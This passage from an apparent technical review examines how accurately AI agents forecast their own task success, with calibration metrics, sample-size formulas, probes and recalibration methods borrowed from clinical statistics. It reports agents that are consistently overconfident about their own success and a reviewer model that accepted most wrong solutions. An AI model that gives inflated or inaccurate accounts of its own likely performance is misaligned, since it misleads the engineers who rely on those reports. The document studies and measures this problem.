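Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse calibrated, and the total errors support this. GLM-5.2's error is smaller than Qwen3.5-9B's mainly because GLM-5.2 succeeded more often. On TBLite, its success rate was 31 percentage points higher than Qwen's, while its average forecast was only 6 points higher. If it had used Qwen's average forecast of 80%, it would have overestimated its success by 7 points instead of 13.

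All three models' forecasts seem to have reflected the difficulty of the tasks much better than the models' own ability. On the harder set, their average forecasts fell by only 2 or 3 points less than their success rates did. But on one task, which involved a connection secured by login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, and GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen3.5-9B did sometimes forecast a low chance of success, such as 18% on another task, which it completed once in 32 attempts.

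GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by forecasting 73% every time. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, against about 0.25 for a constant forecast of their own success rates. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the forecasts separate successes from failures within either set of tasks.

Researchers have mostly tested the leading models of late 2026 on forecasts made after finishing the work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). On tasks whose hidden cases differed by design from the practice cases, the agents anticipated only 27% of the gap between their development and hidden scores. The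 models forecast a score rather than a probability of success, so these overestimates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Newer models can also be poor judges of finished code. As a reviewer in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong solutions.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked some of the latest agents to predict, before starting a task, how long it would take them. The predictions were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. Optimism about success therefore need not extend to time, and evidence about one kind of forecast doesn't carry over to the other.

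### Tasks other than programming

Researchers have studied exam-style questions more than other kinds of agent work. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, tested models with a game. A model could answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and tried to maximise the team's correct answers. This tests how models act on their confidence without asking them to state it. Eight of eleven models gained from choosing which questions to pass on in a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. Newer and larger models tended to choose better, and Claude models did particularly well.

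Even for the best models, choosing to answer correlated only modestly with being able to answer (at most 0.32). Some of that correlation may have come from surface features such as the length of the question. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, as if they were underconfident. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) used yes-or-no forecasts on six sets of questions about facts, law, mathematics and scientific code, and found that a model's average confidence was a poor guide to its average performance.

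Estimates have been less accurate for agents that play text games or shop online, though most of these results come from a small model. Hathidara tested the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts at TextWorld, a text-based game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.578 in TextWorld and 0.462 in WebShop. Missing estimates may explain much of this weakness. In another comparison on WebShop, only 8% of the untrained model's outputs contained a confidence in the required format.

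*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, on five agent benchmarks, including WebShop, with three ways of expressing uncertainty during the work. The model was still overconfident in every combination of benchmark and method, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Reporting confidence during the work may also lower the success rate. Across five models, the average fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate. A separate forecast made before the work would avoid this small drop.

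Financial research provides a test in which the agent can't check the answer when it makes the estimate. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated investment returns, submitted a forecasting model, and stated the chance that it would beat a simple benchmark, the historical average, over a later 360-month period. The table covers cases where the agents concluded that returns were predictable.

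| Agent | Average stated chance | Submitted model beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The agents gave these estimates after their analysis, not before execution, but the outcome still lay in data they hadn't seen. Looking only at positive conclusions is still a fair comparison, because the commercial agents reached a positive conclusion in the main experiments exactly when they put the chance at 50% or more, and well-calibrated estimates would match the results within that group too. The exact percentages added almost nothing to the yes-or-no conclusions. Using them to predict which models would beat the benchmark improved the Brier score by at most 0.005, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

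## Measuring calibration

The least demanding test of calibration compares an agent's average forecast with its success rate, which were 70% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex. An agent can pass this test and still mislead the engineer about particular tasks, because overestimates on some tasks can offset underestimates on others.

### Four levels

Medical statisticians distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues call mean, weak, moderate and strong. The last column of the table below applies them to the engineer's agent.

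| Level | What it requires | What the engineer can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average estimate equals the overall success rate | "These 100 tasks have an average estimate of 40%, so I should get about 40 successes." |
| Weak | Mean calibration, and estimates that are on average neither too extreme nor too timid | "High estimates aren't generally too high, or low ones too low." |
| Moderate | Tasks with the same estimate succeed at that rate | "About 70% of the tasks with an estimate of 70% will succeed." |
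| Strong | The same holds for every combination of facts the forecaster can see | "About 70% will succeed even if I look only at small Python fixes in this repository." |

Mean calibration is enough for planning a budget. A gate needs moderate calibration, at least near its threshold, because it treats all tasks with the same estimate alike. Strong calibration is unachievable in practice, and *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) cites the argument that moderate calibration should be the goal.

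Moderately calibrated estimates can still be wrong for a particular group of tasks. For example, an agent might give a 70% estimate to equal numbers of Python and JavaScript tasks, then succeed at 85% of the Python tasks and 55% of the JavaScript tasks. The estimate matches the average success rate, but it is 15 percentage points too high for a company that works only in JavaScript. Van Calster and colleagues suggest checking calibration separately in important subgroups, as they do for ADNEX in women before and after menopause.

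### Intercept and slope

Two numbers from one equation measure weak calibration:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the agent's estimate, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Researchers fit the equation to the results of many tasks by logistic regression. To get the calibration intercept, they fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which measures whether the estimates are too high overall (a below 0) or too low (a above 0), and by how much. To get the calibration slope, they estimate a and b together. The estimates are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1.

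The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is a simpler check on whether the agent's estimates are too high or too low overall. It is the number of successes divided by the sum of the estimated probabilities of success, so a ratio below 1 means that the agent is overconfident overall.

Suppose an agent states 70% for each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 35. The estimates add up to 70 expected successes, so the O:E ratio is 35/70, or 0.5. The intercept is

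logit(0.35) − logit(0.70) = −0.62 − 0.85 = −1.47

The agent stated odds of success of 7 to 3 but achieved odds of 7 to 13, which are 0.23 times as high, and the logarithm of 0.23 is −1.47. The slope b can't be estimated because it measures how success changes as the estimates change, and the agent gave the same estimate every time. Any a and b that satisfy a + 0.85b = −0.62 fit the data equally well, including a = −1.47 with b = 1 and a = −0.62 with b = 0.

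A second invented agent varies its estimates over 300 tasks.

| Estimate | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Successes | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Success rate | 25% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 75% |

The estimates add up to 150 and the agent succeeds 150 times, so the O:E ratio is 1 and the intercept is 0. The slope is only 0.5, which means the observed log odds are half the stated log odds. At an estimate of 90%, for example, the stated odds are 9 to 1 and the observed odds are 3 to 1, and log 3 is half of log 9. An engineer who lets the agent start every task with an estimate of at least 80% would expect 102 successes from 120 attempts and get 85. She would also turn down tasks estimated at 10% that had a 25% chance of success.

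Clinical models show the same patterns. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its O:E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but its slope was 0.72. In the transIOTA study, ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81, so its estimates had about the right spread but were too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease whose estimates were wrong in both level and spread when researchers tested it in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

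The intercept is harder to compute for agents, because they often state 100% and the logit of 1 is infinite. Researchers have to substitute a slightly lower number, and the intercept depends on which one they choose. If an agent states 100% for every task and succeeds on 22%, its intercept is −5.9 with 99% as the substitute and −8.2 with 99.9%. The O:E ratio is 0.22 either way, so it is the safer summary for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts on SWE-bench Pro averaged 99%.

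### The calibration curve

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee moderate calibration, since estimates can still be wrong in the middle of the range or at one end. A calibration curve shows where the errors are. It plots the success rate against the estimate, so well-calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones below it. Researchers usually draw the curve by smoothing the results, so its height at 60%, for example, depends mostly on tasks with estimates close to 60%.

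Many studies instead plot one point for each of ten equal-sized groups, which can hide large errors. In the heart attack study, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The smoothed curve showed that the model was accurate up to about 15% and overestimated risk above 20%, with the worst errors above 40%, where there was no point. Riley and colleagues add that these errors might not matter, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and very-high-risk patients the same way. An engineer with a gate at 60% should likewise look first at the curve around 60%.

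Language models raise a different problem because they tend to report only a few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" 68% of the time and was right in 79% of those cases.

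These were judgements of finished answers, but forecasts made before a task may cluster in the same way. If they do, most of a smooth curve will cover forecast values with no tasks, so listing the success rate at each common value, with a confidence interval, is clearer.

### What ECE hides

AI researchers usually summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the size of the gaps between estimates and success rates but not whether the estimates were too high or too low. The second invented agent has an ECE of 0.11, and so would an agent whose estimates were 11 percentage points too high on every task.

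Comparing ECE with the difference between the average estimate and the success rate shows whether some groups of estimates were too high while others were too low. ECE can't be smaller than that difference, and the two are equal only if no groups err in opposite directions. Kaddour and colleagues report 0.35 for both when GPT made its estimates before starting the work, so the estimates were too high in almost every group. Three quarters of the way through the work, the average estimate was 0.12 too high but the ECE was 0.19, so some groups of estimates must have been too low.

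Errors can also cancel within a group. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions that required several searches. At each of up to six steps, the agent estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. The ECE over all steps was 0.125, but the estimates were on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth.

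Combining those gaps with the success rates gives the agent's average estimate at each step. It was about 49% at the first step, when 66% of attempts would succeed, and about 45% at the sixth, when only 15 attempts were still running and two of them would succeed. The agent's confidence had hardly changed, although the remaining attempts were much less likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap at each step as well as ECE.

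How researchers group estimates into bins also affects the result. Suppose half of an agent's estimates are 81% and half are 89%, and the corresponding success rates are 95% and 75%. In a bin from 80% to 90%, the average estimate and the success rate are both 85%, so the ECE is zero even though every estimate is 14 percentage points off. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error.

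With limited data, chance pushes ECE up. If ten tasks each have a true 50% chance of success and the agent says so, their success rate will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated agent tested on ten such bins, or 100 tasks in total, would therefore have an ECE of about 0.12. An ECE of 0.10 on 100 tasks might be due to chance alone, but 0.35 is clear evidence of poor calibration. With 100 tasks in each bin, the perfectly calibrated agent's ECE would fall to about 0.04.

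Every choice of bin width is a tradeoff, because wide bins hide errors and narrow ones add noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than the more popular bins of equal width. The two kinds of bins can give very different results when estimates cluster. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge questions, Dai and Wang calculated an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins, using the same answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of this kind of error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

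A constant forecast of the overall success rate gets a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but not a perfect scaled Brier score. The scaled score is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's Brier score to the constant forecast's Brier score, so the constant forecast scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. On SWE-bench Pro, forecasts made before starting the work score about −0.45 for GPT and −3.5 for Gemini.

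Some medical studies use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which also puts cases into groups. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected events, scaled by the variation expected from chance, and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the predictions are calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated. The p-value depends on the grouping and doesn't show the size or direction of the error. It also depends heavily on sample size. If an agent estimates a 70% chance of success for each of 50 tasks in a single group and succeeds on 60% of them, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With 50,000 tasks, a success rate of 69% would differ from the estimate by a highly significant amount, although an error of one point would rarely matter.

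### How many tasks a test needs

The usual rule of thumb in medicine sets a minimum number of cases with the rarer outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, based on repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset. Later guidance recommends 100 cases with each outcome to estimate the slope and AUROC, and 200 with each to draw a calibration curve.

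For an agent that succeeds on 22% of its tasks, success is the rarer outcome, so the rule requires about 455 to 909 tasks. At a 35% success rate, it requires about 286 to 571. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 tasks are enough to establish overconfidence but not to measure each model's performance precisely. The 95% margin of error on Gemini's 22% success rate is about 8 points, far smaller than its 77-point overestimate.

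A calibration curve from 100 cases is unreliable. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. An agent study of the same size could easily make good forecasts look poor or poor forecasts look good.

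Newer methods replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for each measure. Researchers choose how wide a confidence interval they can accept and work out how many cases they need. For the O:E ratio, with an overall event rate φ and N cases, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√((1 − φ) / (Nφ))

In the Covid-19 example, where 43% of patients deteriorated, Riley and colleagues needed 423 patients for a confidence interval 0.22 wide. They needed 949 for an interval 0.3 wide around the calibration slope, which set the minimum for the study.

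The slope is harder to plan for because its precision depends on how much the estimates vary. If the estimates are well calibrated, its standard error follows from three sums over the tasks, with x = logit(p) and w = p(1 − p):

SE(b) = √(Σw / (Σw × Σwx² − (Σwx)²))

Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide requires about 575 tasks if the agent's estimates are spread evenly over 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, but about 5,500 if they are spread evenly over 60%, 70% and 80%. Since language models tend to repeat a few similar numbers, many agent studies may have too few tasks to estimate the slope this precisely, including some that satisfy the rule of thumb.

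*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) offers simpler formulas that assume the logits follow a normal distribution. Estimates concentrated on a few round numbers don't fit that assumption well. Simulation, which *External validation of clinical prediction models* recommends, suits agents better. Researchers can collect estimates for a pilot set of tasks, which takes little effort because the agent doesn't have to attempt them. They then treat the estimates as correct, use them to generate random successes and failures many times, and see how much the results vary at each sample size.

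### Related tasks and repeated attempts

These calculations assume that every task provides independent evidence, but tasks from the same repository may share a confusing layout or an unreliable set of tests. If an agent overestimates its chances on one of them, it will probably do so on the others. For groups of m tasks whose forecast errors have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

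independent tasks. With 100 tasks from ten repositories and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 36, and the margin of error on a 22% success rate grows from 8 points to about 14.

Repeated attempts at the same task are usually even more alike. If an agent attempts 100 tasks 32 times each and the correlation within a task is 0.5, the 3,200 attempts give about as much information as 194 independent ones. More attempts at the same tasks could not raise that figure above 200, but adding 100 more tasks, also with 32 attempts each, would double it.

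Confidence intervals should account for estimates that are not independent. Lin and colleagues resampled whole attempts to calculate uncertainty, because their 954 estimates came from 300 attempts and estimates from the same attempt share one outcome. Researchers with many tasks per repository should likewise resample whole repositories, though the intervals will still be rough if there are only a few repositories.

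### From steps to the whole task

An agent could also estimate its chance of success at each step of a plan and multiply the estimates. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even if the estimate for every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads and fail otherwise. Each step succeeds half the time, so an estimate of 50% for each is calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the estimates are still calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

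The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps can give a less accurate estimate when the task is longer. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the product is about 60%, but the true chance of completing all ten could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, to 95%, if the steps always fail together.

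Multiplying the estimates works if each one is the chance that a step will succeed given that all the earlier steps did. If two steps both need the same coin flip to land heads, the second is certain to succeed once the first has, and 50% × 100% gives the right answer. Lin and colleagues also point out that the problem depends on what counts as a successful step. If a step counts as successful only when the task can still be completed afterwards, the product rule holds by definition, but nobody can directly observe whether the task can still be completed while the agent is working. And if an agent can go back and repair a failed step, the task may succeed even though a step failed, so the product of the individual steps' chances no longer equals the task's chance of success.

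There is little evidence on how strongly steps depend on each other. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation between steps for both models they tested, and beyond the first few steps the product of the steps' success rates was lower than the actual success rate. In chains of separate questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. An agent's own estimates for each step may also be too high, which raises the product. The two errors can offset each other, so a product that matches the success rate on five-step tasks may be badly wrong on twenty-step tasks. An engineer deciding whether to start a task should therefore ask for one estimate of the final result and test it against completed tasks, even if the agent worked through a plan to produce it.

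## Whether self-estimates add anything to simpler predictors

An agent's estimate of its own success can be well calibrated and still be of no use to an engineer. If she already knows that the agent completes most small fixes and few large ones, she learns nothing from an estimate that only repeats this. Medical researchers evaluate new predictors with the same concern in mind. If doctors already know a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking habits, a new blood test is worth its cost only if adding it improves their predictions. That improvement is the test's incremental value.

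### Testing for added value

To measure the incremental value of an agent's estimate, researchers can fit two equations to the results of past tasks:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b logit(r)

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b logit(r) + c logit(p)

Here r is a baseline forecast, such as the past success rate on tasks of the same type, and p is the agent's estimate. The researchers then use both equations to predict the results of new tasks and compare their Brier scores and AUROCs. The tasks have to be new because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit to the tasks used to fit the equations, even if it is pure noise.

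Suppose an agent's work divides equally into four groups.

| Task type | Estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 90% | 90% |
| Small fix | 75% | 70% |
| Large fix | 75% | 30% |
| Large fix | 50% | 10% |

The baseline is the success rate for each type, which is 80% for small fixes and 20% for large ones.

| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rate by type | 0.16 | 0.80 |
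| Agent's estimate | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The agent's estimates are far too high for large fixes, so on their own they have a much worse Brier score than the baseline. They still add information to the baseline, because within each type of fix, the tasks with higher estimates succeed more often. An agent that stated exactly 80% for every small fix and 20% for every large one would be perfectly calibrated but would add nothing to the baseline.

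Gains of this size are hard to detect. In the example, a test would need about 470 new tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement in the Brier score from noise. The confidence interval should also allow for uncertainty in the fitted equations. When Lin and colleagues refitted their predictors in every resample, the intervals for the two main fitted predictors roughly doubled in width.

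### What the engineer can know before the work starts

The simplest baseline is the agent's overall success rate. On SWE-bench Pro, it had a better Brier score than the forecasts of all three models, but it can't rank one task above another. Ranking becomes possible with a separate success rate for each task type. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 97% of attempts at the easiest type of household task and 14% at the hardest. If tasks were split equally between those two types, predicting success from these past rates alone would give an AUROC of about 0.92.

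More detailed descriptions of a task can also predict success. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed a coding agent's attempts at 45,769 tasks, using 54 features of the correct patch, the repository and the wording of the request. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.863. It relied mainly on the size of the repository and the number of scattered edits in the correct patch, which nobody knows before the work starts. The test tasks were a random fifth of the set, so most of them probably shared a repository with tasks in the training data. An engineer who keeps working in the same repositories could benefit from that overlap, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the predictor would work in new ones.

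In the same data, the agent either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 82% of the tasks. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the task itself, so a forecast made in advance could be good, whether it comes from the agent or another source.

Another simple predictor is how long a skilled person would need for the task. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) model the log odds of success as an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty, and cite a finding that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If so, each doubling of that time multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the factor were one half, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks would succeed on about 67% of half-hour tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. No published study appears to have tested whether an agent's own estimate improves on this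 rule.

How hard people find a problem may become a poorer guide to how hard a model finds it as the model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared the known difficulty of mathematics competition problems for students with their difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as predicted from the model's internal activity. The correlation fell from about 0.65 when the model reasoned little to about 0.45 when it reasoned a lot.

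Such predictions come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity in six open models after they read a question but before they wrote anything. The researchers averaged the activity separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then drew a line between the two averages. A new question's score is the position of its activity along this line.

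They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text predictor, which saw only an unrelated model's numerical summary of the question. They trained the probe and the text predictor on trivia questions. The AUROCs below are averages over the six models.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Text predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
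| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text predictor had no access to the model's internal activity, but it did slightly better than the probe on trivia. The probe carried over much better to other factual questions and to simple arithmetic, but none of the methods worked well on word problems. Some models were exceptions. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

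Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results on mathematics by training probes on mathematics questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly to 0.64 when it reasoned at length, even though the model answered more questions correctly with longer reasoning. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss. On programming problems, a probe of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but a predictor based on the words in the problem reached 0.86, so most of the probe's success may have come from recognising hard kinds of problem.

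These probes predict whether a model will answer a single question correctly, and it isn't clear how well they would work for an agent that takes dozens of steps. The decline with longer reasoning is a reason for doubt, since an agent does even more work after reading its task. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

### Predictors that appear during the work

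Once an agent starts work, even crude facts about its progress can predict the result. Hathidara tested two baselines on recorded runs of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent. One combined the step number with the length of the agent's output. The other was token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The lower two rows show what remained of each signal's AUROC after Hathidara removed the part that step number and length could explain.

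| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Token entropy, adjusted | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

In the adjusted rows, which come close to testing incremental value, the agent's stated confidence added almost nothing, whereas token entropy kept much of its predictive power. The WebShop figures are rough because they rest on only about 20 successful steps. For the outputs of an agent trained to predict its own success, step number and length reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, and that agent's stated confidence did better only on WebShop.

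Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with the step number alone as predictors of success. The results differed between HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, and ALFWorld, where their agents had up to 50 steps.

| Task and model | Stated confidence: AUROC; Brier | Step number: AUROC; Brier |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591; 0.251 | 0.562; 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533; 0.300 | 0.755; 0.168 |
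| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293; 0.595 | 0.768; 0.089 |

The step number works well in ALFWorld because successful attempts end early and failed ones tend to run until the budget runs out. On HotpotQA, two thirds of the attempts took exactly three steps, so the step number gave little information about success, and neither predictor was clearly better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step number ranked attempts no better than chance. The model's stated confidence ranked them significantly better, but its Brier score was worse by 0.054.

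A live monitor can use the current step number but not the final length of the attempt. When Lin and colleagues gave the HotpotQA baseline the final length as well, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. That gain is spurious because attempts that ran to the six-step limit mostly failed, and nobody knows in advance which attempts will reach it.

Stated confidence can predict success less well than a baseline and still improve predictions when combined with it, as the invented example showed. The Llama agent's AUROC of 0.293 is well below 0.5, so its confidence tended to be higher when it was going to fail. A fitted equation could give that confidence a negative weight and might predict better with it. Lin and colleagues compared the predictors but did not combine them, so their results don't show whether stated confidence adds anything to the baseline.

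None of these baselines can help decide whether to start a task. Before the first step, every attempt has the same step number and the agent has produced no output to measure, so the baselines give every task the same score and their AUROC is exactly 0.5.

An agent's estimate can do better at that point only if it varies between tasks, and the estimates from Hathidara's untrained agent barely did. When the agent always chose its most likely next word, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. With some randomness in its choices, its first-step estimates had an AUROC of 0.562. An estimate made before the work should therefore have to outperform predictions from task type, expected human time or a text predictor, all of which are available at the same moment. No published study appears to have run that test on agents.

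### Does an agent know more about itself than an outsider does?

Another model can also forecast the agent's success before the work starts, and its forecast may be just as good. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard for self-knowledge under which a model should report on itself more accurately than another model can from the same outside information. This is in effect a test of whether the agent's self-estimate adds anything to the other model's forecast.

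The evidence that models have special knowledge of their own abilities is weak. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and those of the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B were right 78.2% of the time. This comparison is limited evidence, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well as using either model. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and without training, and they conclude that a record of past answers matters more than self-knowledge.

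Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests can hide self-knowledge. The three models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the others' fairly well. On full sets of questions, probes of a model's own activity had no consistent advantage over probes of another model's. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes of a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics.

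They suggest that the advantage comes from each model's own memory of facts. If so, the advantage may be small in programming, where success depends more on working through a problem than on recalling an answer. It would also matter only for tasks on which models differ, which were a minority here.

Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found no sign of it in 21 open models asked about grammar and likely next words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. That is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the paper tested predictions of a model's behaviour rather than its success.

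The game in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, in which models could pass questions to a teammate, is closer to the engineer's problem. On all four question sets, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, tended to keep the questions they could answer, even after the researchers controlled for surface features such as length. But the analysis did not control for whether other models could answer the same questions, so the models may have recognised questions that are easy for any model.

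The most direct evidence on agents comes from a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, in which GPT and Gemini judged finished patches for 25 tasks.

| Author of the patches | Judge | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT | Gemini | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | GPT | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The two judges ranked GPT's patches equally well. Gemini seemed to rank its own patches better than GPT ranked them, but if about seven of the 25 patches were correct, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the gap could easily be chance. GPT had the better Brier score on both sets, mainly because it was less optimistic, so its probabilities for Gemini's patches were more accurate than Gemini's own.

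These were reviews of finished work, and forecasts made before the work could give a different result. Researchers could ask two models to forecast their own and each other's success on several hundred tasks. They could then fit an equation that predicts each agent's success from the other model's forecast, and check whether adding the agent's own forecast improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the engineer could use whichever model's forecasts cost least.

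## Correcting estimates by prompting, recalibration and training

If an agent's estimates are wrong in a consistent way, an engineer can correct them with a formula, without changing the agent. The engineer can also reword the prompt that asks for the estimate, or a developer can train the model to estimate better. The formula needs only a record of past estimates and results, so a new prompt or more training is worthwhile only if it achieves something the formula can't.

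### Recalibration

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* reviews 70 papers of advice. The updates they commonly recommend are recalibrating a model, re-estimating the effects of its individual predictors, and adding new predictors. Recalibration needs the least data. It turns the equation for the calibration intercept and slope into a correction:

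logit(corrected estimate) = a + b logit(stated estimate)

The simplest version keeps b at 1 and fits only a, which multiplies the stated odds by the same factor for every task. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a paper on acute stroke, uses it for cases where the outcome might be more or less common than in the original data. Logistic recalibration, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling, fits both a and b, so it can also moderate estimates that are too extreme.

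Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 50%, 80% and 90% on 100 tasks each, and succeeds on 25, 40 and 50 of them. The intercept shift that makes its average estimate match its overall success rate is a = −1.78, which multiplies the stated odds by 0.17. Logistic recalibration gives a = −1.10 and b = 0.5, which means taking the square root of the stated odds and dividing by 3. An estimate of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The square root of 4 is 2, and dividing by 3 gives odds of 2 to 3, or 40%.

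| | Stated estimate | After intercept shift | After logistic recalibration | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 tasks | 50% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Second 100 tasks | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third 100 tasks | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.353 | 0.233 | 0.226 | |
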